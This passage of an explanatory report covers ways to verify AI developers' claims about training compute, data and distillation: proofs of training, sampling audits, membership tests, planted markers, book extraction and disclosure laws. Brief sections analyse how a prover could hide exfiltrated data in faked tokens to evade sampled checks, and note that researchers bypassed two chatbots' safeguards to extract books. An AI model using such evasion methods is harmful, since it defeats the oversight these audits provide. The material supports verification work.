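The commitment to the new weight then becomes the commitment to the old weight in the next step, which links the steps in a chain. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that avoids leaving the verifier with a million separate proofs. Each proof in Kaizen also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run, and its size does not depend on the number of steps.

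### Why proofs cost so much

These methods need exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results, so most systems convert the model's values to integers. Sun and colleagues, for example, multiply every value by 2¹⁶ and round it to a 32-bit integer. The proof therefore covers this integer version of the training, which differs slightly from the floating-point training that a frontier developer would run.

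The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, these values total about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. They fit on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processes one layer at a time. Until recently, proof software also did not use the parts of the chip that make AI arithmetic fast.

### What researchers have proved so far

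*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) started with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. zkDL and Kaizen reached neural networks with about 10 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover language models but prove only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

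The table includes measurements for VeriLoRA from Xia and colleagues, and figures for logistic regression and Kaizen from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The hardware differed, so only large differences mean much.

| System | What it trains | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (2023) | About 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
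| zkDL (2023) | 10 million parameters | 0.86 seconds per step | About 9 kB per step | 0.19 seconds per step |
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 seconds for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | Weights added to a 13-billion-parameter model | 5.5 minutes per step | Not reported | 47 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Weights added to a language model of unreported size | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |

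zkDL is fast partly because it proves 1,024 steps together. But its checking time grows with the run, so a million steps would keep the verifier busy for about two days. Kaizen takes much longer per step and in return gives the verifier one short proof.

Both networks are about 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. VeriLoRA's model is closer in size, and the training step it proved covered 2,048 tokens. Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take 7.6 billion such steps. Even if proving a step took no longer for Llama than for the smaller model, proving all of them on 16,384 chips would take almost five years. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would take about 150 years, and the proofs would still cover only changes to a small set of added weights.

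VeriLoRA reports an overhead of about 1,000 times ordinary fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report up to 11,100 times for a 7-billion-parameter model, but that implies an ordinary training step takes 0.023 seconds. The chip they used would need about four times as long for the forward pass alone, even at its top speed, so the lower figure is more believable.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by not proving the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on adding up times from tests of separate operations. This could confirm a claim about what a model can do, but not a claim about the compute or data used to train it.

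### The 2026 proposal for frontier runs

In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues proposed a way to prove samples of a frontier training run in the floating-point arithmetic that the chips use. The method ties the proofs to a training specification fixed in advance, hashes of intermediate results, and network traffic that the auditor can observe independently.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them.
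2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. A network tap, or a network card that signs its reports, hashes the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and a calculation at random. The developer repeats that calculation on its own chips and feeds the results into a proof.
4. The proof shows that these results match the earlier hashes and the recorded traffic, and that a random sample of the entries in each matrix product is correct to the last bit.
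5. Each proof also carries a running total of FLOP. Once the total passes the declared limit, the developer can no longer produce a valid proof.

The auditor would learn the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not its architecture.

Checking 4,605 random entries leaves about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries, but a 63% chance if only 0.01% are wrong. The check is therefore weak against small, targeted changes, but a developer that hides a lot of compute has to change much more. If it secretly trains on twice the declared data, for example, half of its batches will not match the published dataset, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. Any extra steps it runs show up in the network traffic. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit costs $15,000 to $25,000. As with re-runs, these checks would not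 detect a separate run elsewhere.

The proposal needs about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. Proving one full step of a Llama-sized run would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. A broader mix of large and small checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

The larger overhead is in the training itself, which would take about 2% to 10% longer. Most of that comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s. The overhead from hashing is an estimate. Peigné and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips.

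Both estimates look optimistic. Xia and colleagues describe a working system that also commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later re-runs samples, though it uses trusted hardware and produces no proofs. It slowed training by 11% to 36%. The proposal also assumes that chips follow the standard rules for floating-point rounding. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) shows that NVIDIA's matrix hardware does not follow them and that its behaviour differs between generations, so each generation may need its own equations. The first version would cover only the main stage of training, in one data centre, for models that use all their parameters for every token. It would therefore not cover DeepSeek-V3 or V4, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

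### Thirteen open problems

Peigné and colleagues list what remains to be solved:

1. Find a faster way to check floating-point matrix products than sampling their entries.
2. Reduce the 90 equations per multiplication and addition to between 30 and 50.
3. Prove backpropagation (the calculation of how each weight should change) in floating-point arithmetic for a language model with at least a million parameters.
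4. Make the backward pass of attention repeatable with less than 5% overhead. It now costs 23% to 82%.
5. Generate the equations for each type of chip automatically from a description of its arithmetic.
6. Build an open-hardware tap that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second.
7. Match the bytes on the network cable to the values in the training software.
8. Observe the traffic between chips inside a server, which a network tap cannot see.
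9. Tell cheating apart from hardware faults that silently change results. A Llama-sized run might have 100 to 1,000 of these.
10. Cover models that use only some of their parameters for each token.
11. Cover reinforcement learning.
12. Cover runs spread over several data centres.
13. Convert ordinary training code into the specification that the proofs use.

Proving backpropagation is the riskiest of these, because if it turned out to be impossible, Peigné and colleagues would have to redesign the protocol. zkDL and Kaizen have already proved backpropagation for models with 10 million parameters, but not in floating-point arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) extends sumcheck to sums that are only approximately equal, which could be a starting point for faster matrix checks.

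### Can sampling make a millionfold overhead affordable?

One participant in the online discussion of *Plan A* argued that even an enormous overhead might not matter, because a verifier needs proofs of only a few random outputs. In that person's experiments with tiny models, proving one output token took over a million times as long as producing it. If an inference data centre used 0.1% of its compute for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. A prover could then fake about a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught. At 17 bits each, those tokens could carry about 2 gigabytes of hidden data.

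But each token depends on all the text before it. If the average context is 10,000 tokens long, the prover has to prove the computation for all of them, and the overhead rises to a factor of about ten billion. The same budget then covers only one token in ten trillion. A prover could send out a one-terabyte model in fake tokens with about a 5% chance of being caught, whereas detection was practically certain under the original calculation.

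The prover could instead commit to the results that the model stores for earlier tokens and prove only the newest step. But it could then also hide data in those stored results, which are roughly 30 kilobytes per token in a large recent model, so a billion false steps could hide about 30 terabytes. Other systems prove a whole generated text at once, which avoids repeating work for earlier tokens. The budget would then cover one text in a billion, which would still give weak protection against a prover that fakes entire texts.

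A lower overhead would help a lot. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of about 250 to 340 times for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model converted to integers. At that overhead, even with 10,000-token contexts, a prover sending out a terabyte in fake tokens would face more than 100 random checks. But the integer version can choose different tokens than the real model does, which gives the prover some room to hide data.

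If proving a training step takes a million times as much compute as running it, proving only a sample of the steps would still take too much. As with re-run segments, the verifier needs 299 proofs for a 95% chance of catching a run in which 1% of the steps are false. For a run of 100,000 steps, those proofs would take about 3,000 times as much compute as the run itself. The sampled pieces have to be much smaller than a step, which is why Peigné and colleagues hash intermediate values and sample individual entries.

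### Errors in the encoding

A proof shows that a set of equations holds, so if a programmer leaves one out, a false statement can pass. Suppose a proof must show that half of 7, rounded down, is 3. The programmer can write this as 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, with a rule that the remainder must be 0 or 1. Without that rule, 7 = 2 × 2 + 3 would also pass, so the prover could claim the answer is 2. Training involves rounding at almost every stage, so programmers have many chances to make this mistake. Tests with honest provers won't reveal it, because their proofs pass either way.

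Xia and colleagues found a serious gap in a reworked public version of zkLLM, a system for proving the outputs of language models. The code rejected incomplete files and corrupted intermediate values, but it accepted proofs after someone had changed the model's weights, because it did not tie the weights to the claim. Peigné and colleagues propose using one public checking program for every model, so that many experts could examine the same code. An error that all the experts missed would affect every developer's proofs.

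Even a valid proof can mislead someone who reads too much into it. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. The proof would correctly show that the large model ran, but customers would not get the extra ability they paid for.

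## Testing a finished model for traces of its training data

Zero-knowledge proofs, re-runs and network recordings all need the developer's cooperation. An outsider without it can still test the finished model, because training leaves traces in the weights that affect how the model predicts text. Most of these tests require the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Someone with the weights, or with an interface that returns probabilities, can measure this, but many commercial chatbots return only their answers.

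### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text or record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

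For a language model, the usual statistic is the loss, the prediction-error score behind Choi and colleagues' memorisation test. It tends to be lower on text the model trained on, so the simplest test flags any text whose loss falls below a threshold. But a nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any model. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a common correction, which uses a reference model that did not train on the text:

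score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

If both models find the rhyme equally easy, its score is zero.

Researchers often grade these tests by their AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The false-positive rate, the share of unseen texts that the test wrongly flags, matters more for accusing a developer.

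### Why early results were misleading

Early studies of membership tests on language models reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many of them used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so the groups also differed in date. For example, an encyclopedia entry about the Chinese balloon seen over North America in 2023 cannot have been in a 2022 dataset, and a classifier can detect this from the text alone. On several published benchmarks, classifiers that did not use the model at all outperformed the membership tests. When researchers drew both groups from the same source and period, most tests did little better than guessing.

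That left open whether the tests were poor or the traces were too faint. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They used LiRA, one of the strongest known tests, which compares a text's loss in the tested model with its losses in many models trained with and without it. Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

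*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a perfect experiment. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and data order for its OLMo 2 models. Banaei and colleagues repeated a 50-billion-token stage of one model's training with the same data in the same order, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the inserted documents, served as the control.

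Training on a new document once raised the average probability of its tokens by about 2%. The effect was real, since the inserted document gained more than its twin in 85% of pairs. But with the twin as reference and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If someone screened 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

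A better statistic raised the detection rate to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it further, to 31%. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were much easier to detect than scientific papers. Repetition also helped here. The original test caught 41% of papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although each group had only about 100 pairs.

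### Pooling many documents

Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a whole collection of documents, which is much easier than testing for a single document. In the OLMo experiment, the difference between an inserted document and its partner averaged 0.0221 in units of loss, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so for one pair the noise is larger than the signal. Averaging 13 pairs divides the noise by √13, to about 0.0086, which makes the expected signal 2.6 times the noise. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the training with a 5% false-positive rate.

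| Reference available to the tester | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most 0.57 | Not reported |
| Checkpoint from before this training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Same stage retrained in a different data order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.77 | 13 |

The small numbers depend on comparable documents that the model was not trained on. Papers that Banaei and colleagues held out also became about 4% more probable per token, apparently because the model had trained on other scientific papers. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Using more documents does not remove this kind of error.

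*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), which proposed the method for language models, suggests that a trusted arbiter with access to the model's probabilities could settle a dispute between a writer and a developer. Other methods use only the model's text. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and then tests it on the rest, so it needs a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also avoids probabilities, but makes an exception for developers that used less than half of the collection.

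### Why ordinary tests cannot prove training on a given work

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary membership test cannot support an accusation because nobody knows its false-positive rate. To find that rate, the accuser would have to train the same model repeatedly without the disputed work and see how often the test still flagged the work. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data, and even one such run could cost tens of millions of dollars.

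Accusers therefore look for substitutes. They can use works published after the training cutoff, but these differ in date from the works being tested. Comparing works published just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but it only tests the newest works, and the developer may have collected its data earlier than the stated cutoff.

An author could instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published book and to its unpublished drafts, but once a book is published, other web pages repeat its details. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on encyclopedia articles and reviews would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that tests for training data often flag samples that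 closely resemble the training data but were not in it. An accused company could point this out in court.

The OLMo experiment measured false positives properly, but only because the institute had published everything needed to repeat the training. For a closed model, a regulator could require the developer to supply an earlier checkpoint as a reference, but the regulator would then have to trust that the checkpoint was genuine and had not been trained on the disputed work.

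### Planted markers

A data owner can avoid this problem by planting a random string, which researchers call a canary, before the developer collects the data. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of a web page. After a developer releases a model, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on them.

If the model never saw the published string, the draw is independent of the model, so the string is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The probability that it ranks in the first k places is k/1,000, or 1 in 1,000 for first place. This is the test's actual false-positive rate, and calculating it doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what else is in its training data. The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes or discusses it elsewhere.

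The newspaper also has to prove that it drew the string fairly, because otherwise it could pick one that any model would predict easily. To prove this, it could publish a hash of the numbered list and let a later public lottery choose the string.

Several independent markers give stronger evidence. The probability that two markers each rank first among 1,000 by chance is one in a million. Weaker results also add up, even if no marker ranks first. Suppose 20 pages each carry a different marker with its own list. About two markers should rank in the top 100 by chance, and the probability that eight or more do is about 1 in 2,400. The newspaper has to choose this rule before looking at the results, because trying many rules would eventually produce an impressive result by chance.

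The main weakness is that the markers leave only a faint trace. Banaei and colleagues also inserted synthetic texts, including random tokens, and got an AUC of only 0.645 with the twin as reference. A data owner would therefore want to insert many markers, or many copies of each, though developers often remove duplicate text. "Copyright traps" are an earlier version of the same idea, but Zhang and colleagues note that they did not come with a bound on false positives.

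A data watermark is a signal spread through ordinary writing. A random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the publisher uses slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text also produces more green words. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green tokens where a human writer would be expected to use about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tests can detect such training when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. That is a lot of text for one author, since 5% of Llama 3.1's training data would be 780 billion tokens.

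### Extracting long passages

Markers cannot help with books already in circulation. For those, the most convincing evidence of training is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Zhang and colleagues put the chance of a false positive at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For a long and distinctive passage, the number of continuations is so large that a match is very unlikely to be luck.

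In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would have only a 0.5% chance of producing all 50.

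A check for false positives tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. In the reported example, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³%, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book and could write out a nearly perfect copy when given the book's opening words. But for most of the 200 books tested, Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 2% of the text. They extracted less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* from any model, including Llama models that had trained on the dataset containing it. A failed extraction is therefore very weak evidence that a book was absent from the training data.

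Extraction can also work on commercial chatbots that do not reveal probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10%. The percentages cannot be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the test settings differed, the researchers had to bypass two models' safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

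Extracting a text from a model can refute a developer's claim that it did not train on that text, but even a complete copy does not show where the developer got it. The model might have learned the text from a pirated library, a purchased e-book or thousands of excerpts on fan sites, so extraction usually cannot refute a claim that the developer did not use a particular library.

### "We did not train on the test questions"

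Developers advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. If the questions were in the training data, a problem called benchmark contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detection methods on models whose training data was known, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has training questions, which developers may use, and separate test questions, which they should not. Dataset inference correctly detected that three OLMo 2 models had trained on the GSM8K training questions. But it also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, although the models had not trained on them, probably because these benchmarks' training and test questions differ in style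 or difficulty, which made the test questions a poor comparison.

Zarzecki and colleagues then applied the method to commercial developers' models. It flagged the GSM8K training questions for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, but not for Google's Gemma 3. They infer that Gemma 3 probably was not trained on those questions. That is reasonable, but the method gave false alarms with OLMo 2, so its results are not conclusive for any of the three families. The results also don't show whether the models were trained on the test questions, which would make their GSM8K scores misleading.

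Partial leaks are even harder to detect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) models a leak in which each question was exposed with some probability, and warns against counting several answers to the same question as independent evidence. If only a tenth of the questions leaked, the average signal would be a tenth as strong, and the tester would need about 100 times as many questions. At the signal strength in the OLMo experiment, the tester would need about 1,300 pairs instead of 13. That is roughly the number of questions in GSM8K's entire test set, and each would have to be paired with a question the model had not seen.

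A benchmark's creators can prepare a sounder test by shuffling their questions before publishing them. A model that never saw the file is no more likely to favor the published order than any other, so the creators can rank that order against 999 random reorderings by the probability the model assigns to each, as with the planted strings. This works only if the developer trained on the questions in their published order.

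### "We did not train on a rival's outputs"

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three developers generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures count requests to Anthropic's own service so, if correct, they show that someone collected the answers, but not which model later trained on them.

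A test of the finished model could help identify the "teacher" model whose answers it was trained on. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how much more likely the later version is than the earlier one to produce each set. The most likely teacher is the one whose answers show the largest increase.

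In controlled experiments, the method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 models. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models known to have trained on its answers. A few dozen training examples could be enough to leave a detectable trace.

When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 stood out clearly. The dates fit, because R1 appeared in January 2025, between QwQ-32B's preview in November 2024 and its final version in March 2025. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. One of them works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation, but anyone with the published weights can repeat the test.

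Identifying the most likely teacher is easier than determining whether there was one. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates and set the threshold using only other teachers, the method wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. A model can also resemble a rival for innocent reasons. Chatbot answers are common on the web, and it can pick up the rival's patterns from a third model that was trained on the rival's outputs.

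The method also needs the teacher's written reasoning, and its accuracy fell to zero when it was given only R1's final answers. Outsiders therefore cannot easily test for distillation from models whose developers hide or summarise the reasoning. Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning, and all three companies it accused have published model weights, so Anthropic could in principle run the test itself, but others would then have to trust its data.

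Developers can also watermark their models' answers, although later training may weaken or remove the signal. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models have an accidental watermark because they use unusual characters more often than other models do. In tests by Rawat and colleagues, models trained on o1's answers also used these characters more often, which the researchers treat as a clue, not proof.

### Filtering, paraphrase and negative results

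Paraphrase weakens most of these signals. Developers often filter out benchmark questions by searching for matching runs of words, but *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that rephrased questions can often get through. An honest developer could therefore publicly report finding no matches and still have trained on reworded questions.

Even a difference in format between the training text and the test text weakens the effect. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers and tested with text taken from PDFs, only about a third of the effect remained, though this estimate is rough. If the noise stayed the same, a tester would need about eight times as many documents to compensate.

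Filters can hide evidence that a model was trained on a text. A chatbot may refuse to print a book that its weights contain, and software that cleans web pages may delete a hidden marker but keep the article around it. Later training also weakens traces. In the OLMo experiment, the earliest documents kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of that stage. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed removed little of what was left.

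A negative result on a single document is therefore very weak evidence that the model didn't train on it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained once on a document, and uses the test that catches 3.8% of such documents with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 49%. For a collection, with an 80% chance of detection and a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to about 17%, provided that the developer would have used the whole collection and that the comparison documents match it.

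## Records of where training data came from

Tests on a finished model give weak evidence about whether it was trained on any single document. If the developer had kept a record of its training data, it could look the document up, but it would also need to show that the record was accurate. A provenance record states where and when the developer got each file or dataset, under what licence, and how the developer filtered or changed it before training.

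Most developers write these records by hand, on web pages they can edit at any time. The usual kind is the "model card", which *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) classes as a self-declared statement, not verifiable evidence. A commitment to the record can at least make later changes detectable.

### One fingerprint for many files

A developer could hash its whole dataset as one file, but it would then have to reveal everything to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the dataset has four files, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs:

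left = H(H(A), H(B))

right = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(left, right)

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that C was in the set, it hands over C, H(D) and the left-hand hash. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D), combines that with the left-hand hash, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The other three files stay secret. With a billion files, the proof needs only 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

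Computing the root takes little compute. At four bytes per token, Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens would fill about 62 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would need about 17 hours, and splitting the work across many cores would shorten that.

The developer can also prove that a file is absent if it sorts the files by hash. Suppose the four hashes begin 1f, 4a, 9c and d3, and the hash of a novel begins 70. The developer shows that 4a and 9c are next to each other, which leaves no room for the novel between them. A dishonest developer could put the files out of order and hide the novel elsewhere. A sparse Merkle tree prevents this by giving every possible hash a fixed place, so the developer only has to show that the novel's place is empty.

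But such a proof covers only one exact file. Adding a space to the novel changes its hash, so the developer could truthfully prove that the novelist's file was absent and still have trained on the book.

The root also cannot show that the developer trained on the committed files. Only re-runs or cryptographic proofs of the training can do that. Like any commitment, the root makes later changes to an entry detectable but doesn't check whether the entry was accurate in the first place, so a developer could commit to a record that labels a pirated e-book "licensed".

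### Signing the record during training

AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, ties the data to the model by doing the training itself. It produces an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a model, in four steps:

1. The user uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface.
2. The platform trains the model with a fixed program in an isolated software environment, and records the settings and the environment.
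3. It hashes the dataset, the starting model, the finished model and the logs, and signs a statement that links the hashes.
4. It writes and signs the bill of materials, and stores the files where only the platform can change them.

Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes, so it added 3% to the running time of the shortest run and less than 0.2% to that of the longest.

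The verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform. One key signs every record, and anyone who stole the key could forge records. A user who broke out of the isolated environment could also falsify a run. To make that harder, the platform does not let users run their own code, and it supports only fairly simple models that classify data or predict numbers. A frontier developer would have to give up its own training software and let a neutral party run the job. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments could later give users more freedom, though verifiers would then depend on the chipmaker again.

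The platform checks a dataset's format but not its quality or purpose, so deliberately corrupted data can pass, and so would a dataset with a false licence.

### How often the labels are wrong

The labels on public datasets can be very unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive a verifier. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. The group went back to the original sources and reduced the share without a licence to about 30%. The correct licences were often stricter than the ones listed on the hosting sites.

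Restrictions also get lost when someone copies text into a new collection and gives the collection its own licence. In a later audit of almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, the group found that fewer than 33% had restrictive licences, although more than 80% of the source material in widely used datasets came with restrictions on commercial use. A developer could therefore copy every dataset's licence label accurately and still publish a misleading record of the restrictions on its training data.

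The date of collection also matters because website owners change their terms. In 2024 the group examined 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets. Within a year, owners had blocked AI crawlers from at least 5% of the text in C4, a large web dataset, and from at least 28% of its most important, actively maintained sources. A record that lists the source only as "public web" does not show whether the developer collected a page before or after its owner objected.

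### What Europe and California make developers publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which requires different details for each kind of source:

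| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider scraped | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
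| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, and from which kinds of product |
| AI-written data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, contains about 20 billion tokens, assuming 100,000 tokens per book. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset could be 15 times the size of Books3 before the provider had to name it.

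The form is no more precise about quantity. For text, providers choose between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, which is too wide for checking a compute claim with the 6 × N × D formula. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised these ranges and argued for exact figures.

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets (California Civil Code, section 3111). *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) counts twelve required categories, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

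xAI sued California to block the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. According to Orr, xAI's main arguments are that the law compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* adds that xAI has the right to pursue the case, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. xAI has appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief the institute filed in July in favour of transparency. The law remains in force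 while the courts decide whether it is constitutional.

### Could an outsider find a false summary?

European summaries of training content have become much more common this year. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including some from all six of those companies, and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none.

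The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 got D+ for both. The highest grades went mostly to small or openly documented models. But the graders assess only what providers wrote on the form and do not inspect the data. Bria AI reported using only licensed data and got B+ and A, partly because the form requires little information about licensed data. If Bria AI had also used unlicensed data, the grading would not have detected it.

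Outsiders could catch some false statements. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives the period of data collection and says that its crawlers respect paywalls. A newspaper could check this against its own server logs, although a crawler's visit to a page does not prove that the page ended up in the training data. If a provider denied training on a rival's outputs, the distillation test from Rawat and colleagues might provide evidence against the denial.

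Omissions are much harder to catch, because most summaries are too vague. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the websites it scraped, although the form requires the main ones. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but readers can't check an allegation like this against a summary that doesn't list sites. Most providers also said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without naming the version. If they had named it, a publisher could at least check whether the archive contained its pages.

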